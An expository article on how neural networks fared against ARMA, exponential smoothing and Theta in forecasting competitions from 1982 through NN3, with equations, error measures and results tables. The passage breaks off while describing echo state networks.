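# Neural networks against ARMA and exponential smoothing in forecasting competitions, 1982 to 2026

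## Forecasting methods, competitions and how forecasts are scored

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's quarterly output. Firms and governments forecast thousands of these series to order stock, plan staffing or schedule power stations. They have mostly relied on two families of statistical methods developed between the 1940s and the 1970s. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, giving older values less weight. ARMA models, and their extended version ARIMA, predict a value from the series' past values and past forecast errors. Neural networks can represent much more complicated patterns than either family, so one might expect them to forecast better. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from forecasting competitions, in which organisers provide the same past data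 for many methods and score the forecasts on values the forecasters have not seen.

Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, an encyclopedic review of the field, conclude that simple methods such as exponential smoothing matched or beat ARIMA and neural networks in the early large contests. The simple methods began losing in about 2018, first to a system that combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and later to machine-learning methods that did not include a statistical model. The winners mostly trained one model on many series at once, and in the retail contests they also had data on prices, promotions and holidays. Forecasters who had only a few short series gained much less from the newer methods.

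### How a competition works

The organisers of a forecasting competition collect a set of time series and withhold the last few values of each, called the holdout. Participants receive the earlier values, called the history, and submit forecasts of the withheld ones, which the organisers compare with the holdout. A forecast's horizon is the number of steps ahead it reaches. The M4 competition, the fourth in a line of contests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s, ran from January to May 2018 on 100,000 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that participants had to forecast 6 years ahead for yearly series, 18 months for monthly series and 48 hours for hourly series.

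Hiding the last values matters because a model can fit the past well and still forecast badly. OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS*, part of an online forecasting textbook, fits an ARIMA model and an exponential-smoothing model to quarterly cement production from 1988 to 2007. Both have an average percentage error of 4.37% over those years, and ARIMA has a slightly smaller squared error. Over the next 25 quarters, the smoothing model has the lower percentage error, 6.99% against 7.72%. One series is not enough to decide which family is better, but this example shows why nobody should rank methods by their fit.

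A competition normally has one cut-off date per series, which forecasters call a fixed origin. The alternative is a rolling origin, where they forecast from one date, move the date forward, forecast again, and average the errors. Hewamalage et al. list both as options for dividing the data and consider the choice hard because the values of a series depend on one another and their behaviour changes over time. A fixed origin yields only one set of forecasts per series, so luck can greatly affect any single result, and organisers use many series to compensate.

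An error of 5% means little on its own, since some series hardly move and others fluctuate widely. Organisers therefore run a few reference methods on the same data. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with at least a random walk (which repeats the last value), ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the Theta method.

### Exponential smoothing

The simplest version keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and updates it whenever a new value arrives. Write $y_t$ for the value at time $t$ and $f_t$ for the forecast of it made one step earlier. Then

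$$f_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha) f_t ,$$

where the smoothing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Take a history of 100, 110, 105 and 115, a weight of 0.5 and a first forecast of 100. The next forecasts are 100, 105, 105 and finally 110. If one substitutes the equation into itself again and again, the value from $j$ steps before the latest one turns out to carry a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$, as MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* notes. Here the latest value, 115, counts for a half, 105 for a quarter, 110 for an eighth, and so on back to the starting forecast.

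Simple exponential smoothing has no trend, so it gives the same forecast, 110, for every horizon. With a weight of 1 it becomes the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Software usually picks the weight and the starting forecast by minimising the squared one-step errors over the history. Only these two values need estimating, so a few dozen observations are often enough.

Charles Holt added a trend in 1957. His method keeps a second running estimate, the slope $b_t$, beside the level $\ell_t$, and forecasts $h$ steps ahead with $\ell_t + h\,b_t$. A straight line of this kind tends to overshoot at long horizons. Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie therefore damped the trend, by multiplying the slope by a factor $\phi$ below 1 at each further step:

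$$f_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b_t .$$

With a slope of 2 units a month and a damping factor of 0.9, the forecast rises by 1.8 units in the first month and 1.62 in the second, and its total rise never exceeds 18. Agathangelou and colleagues describe damped methods as arguably the most popular single methods for automatically forecasting many series.

In 1960, Peter Winters added a seasonal term for each month or quarter, which the method also updates as new values arrive. The terms can be additive (December sells 40 units more than the average month) or multiplicative (December sells 20% more).

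### ARMA and ARIMA

An ARMA($p,q$) model treats each value as a weighted sum of the last $p$ values and the last $q$ errors, plus a new error that nobody can predict:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} .$$

The terms in past values are the autoregressive (AR) part, and the terms in past errors are the moving-average (MA) part. To forecast one step ahead, the forecaster sets the unknown new error to zero, its average. To forecast two steps ahead, the forecaster uses the one-step forecast in place of the value not yet observed. In an ARMA(1,1) model, the forecasts from time $n$ are $f_{n+1} = c + \phi_1 y_n + \theta_1 \varepsilon_n$ and $f_{n+2} = c + \phi_1 f_{n+1}$.

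ARMA models suit a series that fluctuates around a fixed average, but sales and output often drift or grow. Forecasters handle this by differencing, which means modelling the changes, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, and then adding the forecast changes back onto the last value. Differencing turns a series that climbs by about 3 units a month into one that fluctuates around 3. The "I" in ARIMA stands for "integrated", which refers to the adding back. ARIMA($p,d,q$) means an ARMA($p,q$) model of a series after $d$ rounds of differencing. For monthly data, forecasters can also subtract the value from twelve months earlier, which removes a stable seasonal pattern.

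An analyst or a program has to choose $p$, $d$ and $q$, and any of these choices can go wrong on a short series. Statistical tests guide the choice of $d$, though Petropoulos and colleagues caution that these tests have little power. For $p$ and $q$, software usually compares candidate models by an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

### Where the two families meet

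Simple exponential smoothing is in fact an ARIMA model. Let $\varepsilon_t = y_t - f_t$ be the one-step error. The smoothing equation then becomes $f_{t+1} = f_t + \alpha\varepsilon_t$: move the forecast by a fraction of the latest miss. Since $f_t = y_t - \varepsilon_t$, the next value is

$$y_{t+1} = f_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1} = y_t - \varepsilon_t + \alpha\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} ,$$

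and so

$$y_{t+1} - y_t = \varepsilon_{t+1} + (\alpha - 1)\,\varepsilon_t .$$

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$: one difference, no autoregressive term, one past error. In the small example above the last error was $115 - 105 = 10$. The ARIMA forecast is therefore $115 - 0.5 \times 10 = 110$, the same number that smoothing gave. (Some texts, among them *Forecasting with the IMA(1,1) Model*, put a minus sign before $\theta$, in which case $\theta = 1 - \alpha$.)

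The versions with a trend also have equivalent ARIMA models, which OTexts lists with their parameters. Here $\beta$ is the weight given to each error when updating the slope.

| Exponential smoothing with | Equivalent model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| level only | ARIMA(0,1,1) | $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$ |
| level and trend | ARIMA(0,2,2) | $\theta_1 = \alpha + \beta - 2$, $\theta_2 = 1 - \alpha$ |
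| level and damped trend | ARIMA(1,1,2) | $\phi_1 = \phi$, $\theta_1 = -(1-\alpha) - \phi(1-\beta)$, $\theta_2 = \phi(1-\alpha)$ |

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA overlap only partly. ARIMA has no equivalent of the smoothing models that multiply their components instead of adding them, and exponential smoothing doesn't include models of series that keep returning to a fixed average, as ARIMA does.

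Both families also fit into one general form, the state-space model. It has one equation for the value one observes and another for a hidden state, such as the level, that changes over time. For simple exponential smoothing, OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* gives

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t , \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\varepsilon_t .$$

An ARMA(1,1) model without a constant takes almost the same shape if the state $x_t$ stands for the next forecast:

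$$y_t = x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t , \qquad x_t = \phi_1 x_{t-1} + (\phi_1 + \theta_1)\,\varepsilon_t .$$

Setting $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$ turns the second pair of equations into the first. Exponential smoothing began as a method for producing single-number forecasts. In state-space form, with a probability distribution for the errors, it becomes a full statistical model, with prediction intervals around each forecast and a likelihood that software can use to choose automatically which of trend, damping and seasonality to include. Forecasters often call this family of models ETS, for error, trend and seasonality.

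ARIMA can forecast less accurately than a special case of itself. A wider class of models can always fit the history at least as well, but forecasting with it requires picking the right model and estimating its parameters from the same short record. Mistakes in these steps can reduce accuracy by more than the extra flexibility improves it. Neural networks have the same problem, more severely.

### Theta, Naive 2 and Comb

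Three further statistical methods appear throughout the competition results, usually as the marks to beat.

Vassilios Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos published the Theta method in 2000, and it won the M3 competition. In its original form, it first removes the seasonal pattern and fits a straight line through the series. It then builds a second series by doubling each value's distance from that line. The method extends the line, forecasts the second series by simple exponential smoothing, averages the two results and puts the seasonal pattern back. The smoothing forecast is flat, so the average has half the slope of the fitted line. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that Theta amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a constant drift, so it is closely related to the methods above.

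Naive 2 forecasts the next value as the last value, adjusted for season. Suppose December sales were 120, and sales usually run 20% above average in December and 10% below average in January. Dividing 120 by 1.2 gives an adjusted value of 100, and multiplying that by 0.9 gives a January forecast of 90. If the series has no seasonal pattern, Naive 2 repeats the last value.

Comb is the plain average of forecasts from simple, Holt's and damped exponential smoothing. These methods differ mainly in how far they carry a trend forward, so averaging them gives a compromise when past data don't show how far the trend will continue. Agathangelou and colleagues describe Comb as the benchmark for every other method in M4, and only 17 entries beat it.

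### Neural networks and boosted trees

A neural network for forecasting usually starts from a window of past values, say the last twelve months. The network passes these inputs to a layer of hidden nodes. Each node multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds them up with a constant, and puts the sum through a curved function $g$; the output adds up the results. With $p$ past values and $k$ hidden nodes,

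$$f_{t+1} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \; g\!\left(a_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ji}\, y_{t+1-i}\right) .$$

With enough nodes, the curved function lets the network approximate practically any smooth relation between a window of past values and the next value. The network would otherwise be an ordinary autoregressive model.

To train the network, the forecaster slides the window along the history, so that values 1 to 12 are the inputs for predicting value 13, values 2 to 13 for predicting value 14, and so on. A training program goes through these examples many times, adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error between each prediction and the true value. Five years of monthly data yield 48 examples, but even a small network with twelve inputs and five hidden nodes has 71 weights to set, so it can easily fit the random noise in a single series along with its pattern. To forecast more than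 one step ahead, the forecaster either feeds the network's own forecasts back in as inputs or gives the network a separate output for each step.

A recurrent network has no fixed window. It processes the series one value at a time and carries a memory $h_t$ forward, which each new value changes:

$$h_t = g(a + w\,y_t + u\,h_{t-1}) .$$

Simple exponential smoothing has the same structure, but its memory is a single number, the level, it uses no curved function, and its weights are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. A recurrent network has many such numbers and sets all the weights by training. The usual type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates, which are small sub-networks whose outputs between 0 and 1 control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new value to let in. The gates make it easier to preserve information from many steps back.

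Gradient-boosted trees are another flexible forecasting method. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether last week's sales exceeded 20 units and whether the product is on promotion, and assigns a number to each final group. One small tree gives only crude forecasts. Boosting fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on for hundreds or thousands of trees, then adds their outputs together. LightGBM is a widely used program for fitting these models. The inputs can be past values, averages over recent weeks, calendar dates, or covariates, meaning outside information such as prices and holidays. Ordinary boosted trees cannot extrapolate a rising trend much beyond the values in the training data, so forecasters often remove the trend or rescale the series first.

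The line between statistical and machine-learning methods is blurry. Petropoulos and colleagues report that most people call a method statistical if it prescribes an equation for how the data arise, and machine learning if it learns the relation from examples. In the competition literature, "statistical" covers exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and their combinations. A pure machine-learning method uses none of these as a component, and a hybrid combines statistical and machine-learning methods in one system.

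### Local and global models

A forecaster with 1,000 products can fit a separate local model to each product's history, or fit one global model, with a single set of weights, to all the histories and use it to forecast every product. Competition papers call the global approach cross-learning.

Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models are nearly always local, meaning that each series gets its own smoothing weight or coefficients. Neural networks and boosted trees can be either local or global, where a global model is fitted to many series at once. In the early competitions, researchers mostly trained networks on one series at a time. The successful entries from 2018 on were largely global, which gave them far more examples for each weight. For instance, 1,000 five-year monthly series would give the small network described earlier 48,000 examples instead of 48. A global model can still forecast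 each series differently because the inputs differ, and those inputs can include the product's category or store.

### sMAPE, MASE and OWA

To compare forecasts across series, organisers need an error measure that does not depend on the units, because it makes no sense to average errors in tonnes of cement with errors in hotel nights. M4 combined two such measures.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value. For a horizon of $h$ steps after a history of $n$ values,

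$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{h} \sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} \frac{2\,|y_t - f_t|}{|y_t| + |f_t|} .$$

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200%. Despite its name, it penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores about 67%. It also breaks down near zero. When a product sells nothing, any forecast above zero scores the full 200%, whether for one unit or a thousand.

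The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, avoids percentages. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed it in 2006 in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides the average error over the holdout by the average error that a naive forecast made within the history:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} |y_t - f_t|}{\dfrac{1}{n-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-m}|} .$$

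Here $m$ is the length of the season, 12 for monthly data and 1 for data with no season, so the naive forecast in the denominator repeats the value from one season earlier. Older measures divided each error by a benchmark's error for the same period. Hyndman and Koehler objected that such ratios can have an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the benchmark's error is sometimes close to zero. MASE instead divides by an average over the whole history, which is much steadier. But a MASE above 1 does not prove that a method lost to the naive forecast, because the denominator measures errors over short steps in the past and the numerator may cover horizons of a year or more.

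The overall weighted average, or OWA, makes the comparison with a benchmark on the holdout itself. It divides each measure by the score of Naive 2 and takes the mean of the two ratios:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right) .$$

Naive 2 scores exactly 1, and lower scores are better. Suppose the earlier history of 100, 110, 105 and 115 is followed by 106 and 112. Simple exponential smoothing forecast 110 for both values, and the naive method, which equals Naive 2 here because there is no season, forecast 115 for both. Within the history, the naive method's absolute errors were 10, 5 and 10, an average of 8.33.

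| | Exponential smoothing | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 110, 110 | 115, 115 |
| Absolute errors | 4, 2 | 9, 3 |
| Average error | 3 | 6 |
| MASE | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| sMAPE | 2.75% | 5.39% |

Exponential smoothing had a MASE ratio of 0.50 and an sMAPE ratio of 0.51, so its OWA was about 0.505. Its errors were roughly half those of the benchmark.

M4 computed sMAPE and MASE for each series, averaged each measure over all the series, and only then divided by the averages for Naive 2. This order can change which method wins. Suppose a method has a MASE of 0.2 on one series and 1.5 on another, while Naive 2 has 0.1 and 2.0. Averaging the two ratios, 2.0 and 0.75, would give 1.375, so the method would lose to Naive 2. Dividing the averages, as M4 did, gives 0.85/1.05, or 0.81, so the method would win. Series with large errors therefore count for more in an M4 score, and a method can earn a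 good OWA while losing to Naive 2 on many easy series.

A more basic objection to using two measures at once is that the best forecast depends on the measure, even for someone who knows the odds perfectly. If a product sells nothing in six weeks out of ten and ten units in each of the other four, a forecast of zero has the smallest expected absolute error, and hence the best expected MASE, while a forecast of four has the smallest expected squared error. Zero is also the best forecast under sMAPE in this case, if a correct forecast of zero counts as no error, but in general the best forecast under sMAPE has no simple formula and need not match that of either other measure. For this reason, Petropoulos and colleagues consider it usually senseless to judge one set of point forecasts by several measures. The objection is strongest for sales that often drop to zero. For series that stay well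 above zero, as in the worked example, sMAPE and MASE tend to agree closely.

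## The M and M3 competitions, 1982 to 2000

In the 1970s many statisticians expected ARIMA models to forecast better than exponential smoothing. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins had published a procedure for choosing such models in 1970, which forecasters called the Box-Jenkins method. An analyst plots the series, examines how strongly its values correlate with earlier ones, proposes a model and estimates it, then tries another if the leftover errors still contain a pattern. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series in 1974, and Box-Jenkins did better than exponential smoothing.

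Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon got the opposite result in 1979 with 111 series. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, report that Naive 2 was on average 1.4% more accurate than Box-Jenkins in that study, and simple exponential smoothing was 2.61% more accurate.

Makridakis and Hibon presented their work to the Royal Statistical Society, where it was poorly received. Hyndman quotes from the published discussion in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Maurice Priestley held that a method's performance depends on the model that the series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify it. If so, a simple method should beat Box-Jenkins only when the analyst has chosen the wrong ARIMA model. Chris Chatfield suspected that this had happened, and wrote that "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Makridakis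 and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted Priestley's theory. Hyndman agrees with them on this point because he thinks real data come from processes far more complicated than any model a forecaster could write down.

### The 1982 competition

Makridakis answered the charge of incompetence with a bigger test in which specialists ran the methods. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) used 1,001 series from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The series ranged from 9 to 132 values in length. The specialists forecast 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead, using 15 methods and nine variants. Most of the variants applied one of the other methods to seasonally adjusted data.

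Box-Jenkins took an analyst more than an hour per series, so the full set of 1,001 would have taken over a thousand hours. One of the automatic programs forecast the full set in about three hours of computer time. The organisers therefore let the experts run Box-Jenkins and two other laborious methods on a subsample of 111 series, taking every ninth series starting from the fourth.

Makridakis and colleagues ranked all 24 methods on each series and horizon, then averaged the ranks. On the subsample, the average ranks of Box-Jenkins and seasonally adjusted simple exponential smoothing differed by 0.09, less than the 0.36 needed for statistical significance at the 1% level. The table shows how many places above simple smoothing three methods ranked, with a minus sign meaning below.

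| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt | 2.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Holt-Winters | 2.22 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Box-Jenkins | 1.13 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Needed for significance | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.40 |

Only the smoothing methods with a trend were significantly better than simple smoothing, and only on yearly data, where trends matter most. (Holt and Holt-Winters are the same method when there is no season.) But the subsample had just 20 yearly series, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for Box-Jenkins. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) wrote that simple models were more accurate than ARIMA in the 1979 study and in the first two M competitions. The 1982 rankings support a weaker claim, that an hour of expert work per series brought no reliable gain over a method a computer could run unattended.

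The ranking of methods depended on the type of data. Simple methods did best on series from individual firms, and more elaborate ones did best on national economic series. Emanuel Parzen's ARARMA method, a relative of Box-Jenkins, had an average percentage error of 18.4% on the firm-level data and 11.2% on the national data. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that firm-level and monthly series contain more noise, which limits what a sophisticated method can add. They also believed that some of these methods extrapolated trends too far.

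Averaging helped as well. The plain average of six methods ranked better than any of the six, and also better than a weighted average based on how the methods' past errors had varied together. Makridakis and Hibon later summed up the competition in four findings:

- Sophisticated methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.
- The ranking of methods changes with the error measure.
- A combination of methods is on average more accurate than its components.
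- Accuracy depends on the horizon.

### How statisticians received it

Seven outside experts criticised the study in print at the invitation of the *Journal of Forecasting*. Armstrong and Lusk, who edited the exchange, also collected seven referees' ratings of the paper, two of them their own (*Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, 1983). Five of the seven referees called the paper extremely important to researchers. The main complaint was that its 34 tables were hard to read.

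Everette Gardner, then an officer in the US Navy, saw no important advantage for Box-Jenkins anywhere in the results. He was more impressed by Rudolf Lewandowski's commercial system, which was the best at long horizons. Gardner thought it succeeded because it usually let the trend fade as the forecast went further ahead. The damped trend method he later developed with McKenzie uses the same idea. He disagreed with Makridakis about averaging. The six-method average had the better percentage errors and ranks, but some of its components had smaller squared errors, and he considered squared error the most important measure for managing stock.

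Michael Geurts pointed out a flaw in that measure. An average of squared errors over many series depends mostly on the series with the largest numbers, so a method that forecasts national output well can look better than one that is more accurate on everything else. He also tried to reconcile the competition's results with Newbold and Granger's. Two experienced analysts can choose different ARIMA models for the same series, so the 1982 models may not have been the best. Newbold and Granger may also have used a poor version of exponential smoothing, or series that happened to suit ARIMA. Geurts proposed running their procedure on the 1,001 series to find out.

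Newbold objected to the whole approach, arguing that a single competition could not settle so complex an issue, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page. His objection had merit, because the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the type of data. But after the competition, advocates of complex methods had to show that the added complexity improved forecasts. Hyndman credits the competition with shifting researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to their forecasting accuracy, and with making researchers aware of overfitting.

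### M2

The second competition had only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six from the US economy. It ran in real time from 1987, and its results appeared in 1993. Participants could question the companies, use their own judgement and revise their approach after seeing how their first forecasts did. The results agreed with those of 1982. Armstrong (2001) notes in *Should We Redesign Forecasting Competitions?* that the forecasters did not use the extra knowledge available, perhaps because they had no systematic way to work it into a forecast.

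### Neural networks on the 1982 series

The 1982 competition included no neural networks. Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996), in *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, later trained networks on series from the competition under its ground rules. They compared the networks' forecasts with those the original experts had produced using six statistical methods. The networks did significantly better across the monthly and quarterly series. They did particularly well on discontinuous series, such as those with sudden jumps, as one would expect since they do not assume a smooth or linear pattern.

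Hill and colleagues claimed no such advantage on yearly data. Yearly series tend to be the shortest, so a network trained on one has very few examples to learn from.

The monthly and quarterly result also calls for caution. The experts of 1982 produced their forecasts for a competition, whereas Hill and colleagues worked on data whose holdout values had been available to researchers for over a decade. Even researchers who follow the rules strictly can be influenced by knowing the answers, for example when deciding which network design to report. Hill and colleagues also compared the networks with the 1982 versions of six of the 24 methods.

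A third reason comes from *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, in which Faraway and Chatfield fitted various networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers and compared them with Box-Jenkins and Holt-Winters. Training sometimes failed to converge, or converged on a solution that was only locally the best. Some networks fitted the past closely but forecast badly. Chatfield, who had doubted Makridakis's skill with Box-Jenkins in 1979, concluded with Faraway that it was unwise to use networks as a black box. Results from one series cannot refute a result from many, but these show how much a network's forecasts depended on choices that another researcher might make differently.

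### M3

Makridakis and Hibon ran a third competition in 1998, hoping to settle the matter. They especially wanted entries from neural-network researchers, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page. It used 3,003 series, which the International Institute of Forecasters breaks down into 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 others. Yearly series had at least 14 values, quarterly ones 16 and monthly ones 48, and the longest series had 126.

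There were 24 methods, including several commercial programs. The main accuracy measure was sMAPE, and the published averages over all series and horizons include these:

| Method | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01% |
| ForecastPro | 13.19% |
| ForecastX | 13.49% |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins | 14.01% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 14.32% |
| Autobox (three versions) | 14.41%, 15.23%, 15.33% |
| Naive 2 | 15.47% |

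ForecastPro, ForecastX and Autobox are commercial programs. Autobox fits ARIMA models, and the automatic Box-Jenkins entry was ForecastPro restricted to ARIMA models. The four ARIMA entries ranged in accuracy from slightly better than simple exponential smoothing to barely better than Naive 2. Theta was about 4% more accurate than Comb.

The spread among the ARIMA entries suggests that the method of selecting a model mattered at least as much as the model family. Results from later free software support this. In a recalculation of the M3 errors, Theta scored 12.76%, an automatic exponential-smoothing program 13.07%, and an automatic ARIMA program 13.57%. A simple average of the two programs' forecasts scored 12.77%, almost the same as Theta.

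Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, compared the results with those of the earlier contests and concluded that the four findings of 1982 still held. Hyndman doubts that M3 supported the first of them so clearly. Theta looked complicated when its inventors published it, and Hyndman and Billah didn't show how simple it was until 2003. ForecastPro was complex, since it chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. But the finding was only that complex methods are not *necessarily* better, so ForecastPro's good result doesn't contradict it.

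### The one neural network in M3

Despite the organisers' efforts, M3 attracted only one neural-network entry, Automat ANN. The computing time needed to train networks on 3,003 series probably deterred other entrants. Balkin and Ord (2000) describe their method in *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series*. It chose the network's structure automatically, including how many past values to feed in and how many hidden nodes to use, so it could process thousands of series without an analyst.

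Automat ANN did relatively poorly, which Hyndman attributes to the series being short. Even the longest, with 126 values, would give the small twelve-input network described earlier only 114 training examples. A yearly series of 14 values would give a network with four inputs only ten.

The 1982 series were just as short as those in M3, so short series alone can't explain why the networks of 1996 won and the one in M3 lost. The difference more likely comes from how the two tests were run. Balkin and Ord submitted forecasts to organisers who held the true values, while Hill and colleagues scored their own networks on published data. The opponents had also improved. Automat ANN faced Theta and ForecastPro, and a network that could beat the exponential smoothing of 1982 might still have lost to these. Automat ANN was also fully automated, so nobody was there to notice when training had gone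 wrong on a particular series, a danger Faraway and Chatfield had described. Nobody has run both sets of networks on both sets of series, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

M3 is the better test of the two because the forecasters did not know the actual values in advance. It is good evidence that one automatic way of fitting networks, available in the late 1990s, could not compete with the best statistical methods on short business and economic series, but it is weak evidence about neural networks in general. Three versions of a single ARIMA program differed by almost one percentage point of sMAPE, and other network designs could have differed by as much or more.

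The M3 results also don't show which part of Automat ANN was at fault. Armstrong objected that every entry combined many procedures, for seasonal adjustment, outliers, trends and so on, but the organisers scored only the final forecast. An entry that handled trends badly would score poorly even if its neural network worked well. Armstrong proposed starting from one good basic model, changing a single procedure at a time and testing each version on the same data.

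## The NN3 and NN5 competitions for neural networks, 2006 to 2008

M3 included only one neural network, which had an sMAPE of 14.1%, so it showed little about what other networks could do. In October 2006, Sven Crone and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos opened a competition meant to attract many more networks. In their call for entries, *NN3*, they wrote that they hoped to measure how far neural networks had progressed in forecasting and to spread knowledge of good practice. They invited all methods of "computational intelligence", which covers neural networks, fuzzy predictors, regression trees, support vector regression (which fits a curve while ignoring small errors) and hybrids of these. The software company SAS and the International Institute of Forecasters funded the contest.

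### The NN3 series

Entrants had about seven months to forecast either 111 monthly series or a smaller set of 11. Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011) report in *Advances in forecasting with neural networks* that both sets came from M3's monthly industry data. The organisers chose short and long series, with and without seasonal patterns, to see where each kind of method did well. The histories ranged from 52 to 126 months (Lemke and Gabrys, 2008), and entrants had to forecast the next 18.

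Researchers already had the M3 data, including the values to be forecast, so the organisers hid the identity of the series. This seems to have worked on at least one team, which knew only that the series were monthly and thought they were financial.

Because NN3 reused M3 data, the organisers could compare the new networks with M3's statistical methods and its one network, Automat ANN, on the same series. NN3 therefore tested networks on short business series again.

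### Results

NN3 drew 59 submissions, which made it the largest forecasting competition for computational intelligence up to then. On the full set of 111 series, the organisers compared 22 networks and other computational-intelligence methods with 11 statistical ones. A new and complex statistical method did better than all the benchmarks. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, reprint many of the other scores, including these:

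| Method | sMAPE | Rank by sMAPE | Rank by MASE | Rank by MdRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 14.89% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Echo state networks | 15.18% | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| ForecastPro | 15.44% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 15.90% | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Comb | 15.93% | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Autobox (automatic ARIMA) | 15.95% | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Second-best network (Flores) | 16.31% | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 16.42% | 9 | 7 | 16 |
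| Automat ANN | 16.81% | 13 | 7 | 7 |

The best network entry, a group of echo state networks, had an sMAPE 0.3 percentage points higher than Theta's and 0.7 lower than that of damped exponential smoothing. It was the only one of the 22 computational-intelligence methods to beat damped smoothing on this measure.

The entry's rank changed a lot with the error measure. MdRAE, the median relative absolute error, divides each error by the error of a naive forecast for the same month and takes the median ratio, so a few terrible forecasts hardly affect it. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, is an average with no upper limit, so a few terrible forecasts can raise it substantially. An entry that ranks second on MdRAE and eleventh on MASE was probably very accurate on typical series and far off on a few.

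How much progress there appears to have been since M3 also depends on the error measure. Four networks beat Automat ANN on sMAPE, but on MASE this older network was more accurate than the echo state networks, scoring 1.21 against their 1.25.

Crone and colleagues concluded from the results that networks could handle complex data, including short and seasonal series, better than expected. The echo state networks were the best of all methods on the short seasonal series, which the organisers considered the hardest, and ensembles of computational-intelligence methods did better than combinations of statistical methods. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues judged the networks' accuracy in the same results unexceptional overall.

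These two judgements are compatible, because one is about the best networks and the other is about all of them. The second mattered more to a forecaster in 2007, because someone who picked one of the 22 methods without knowing the results would almost certainly have picked one that did no better than damped smoothing. The best of 22 entries also tends to look better than it is, since luck helps decide which one ranks first. This applies even more to the result for short seasonal series, which is based on only some of the 111 series.

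### The echo state networks

The echo state entry came from a machine-learning seminar led by Herbert Jaeger at Jacobs University Bremen. In *Stepping forward through echoes of the past*, Ilies, Jaeger and colleagues report that they first programmed damped exponential smoothing and Theta as baselines. The five students then each tried one kind of computational-intelligence method: ordinary feed-forward networks, support vector regression, methods that look for similar episodes in the past, and two that split a series into waves. None of these did better than exponential smoothing. This is useful evidence because the team wanted machine learning to win, and cited Makridakis and Hibon's scepticism as a reason for entering.

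They then turned to echo state networks. An echo state network is a recurrent network in which most of the weights are random and never change. Its hidden nodes form the reservoir. In a common form,

$$h_t = (1-\gamma)\,h_{t-1} + \gamma\, g(W h_{t-1} + V y_t) , \qquad f_{t+1} = U h_t ,$$

where $h_t$ holds the state of all the nodes, $g$ is a curved function and $\gamma$ controls how fast the memory fades, much like the weight in exponential smoothing. The program draws $W$ and $V$ at random and keeps them. It estimates only the output weights $U$, by minimising

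$$\sum_t \lVert y_{t+1} - U h_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert^2 ,$$

in which the second term penalises large weights. This is a linear regression with an exact solution, so training cannot get stuck as it did for some of Faraway and Chatfield's networks. But the random part affects the forecasts, and two networks with the same settings will disagree.

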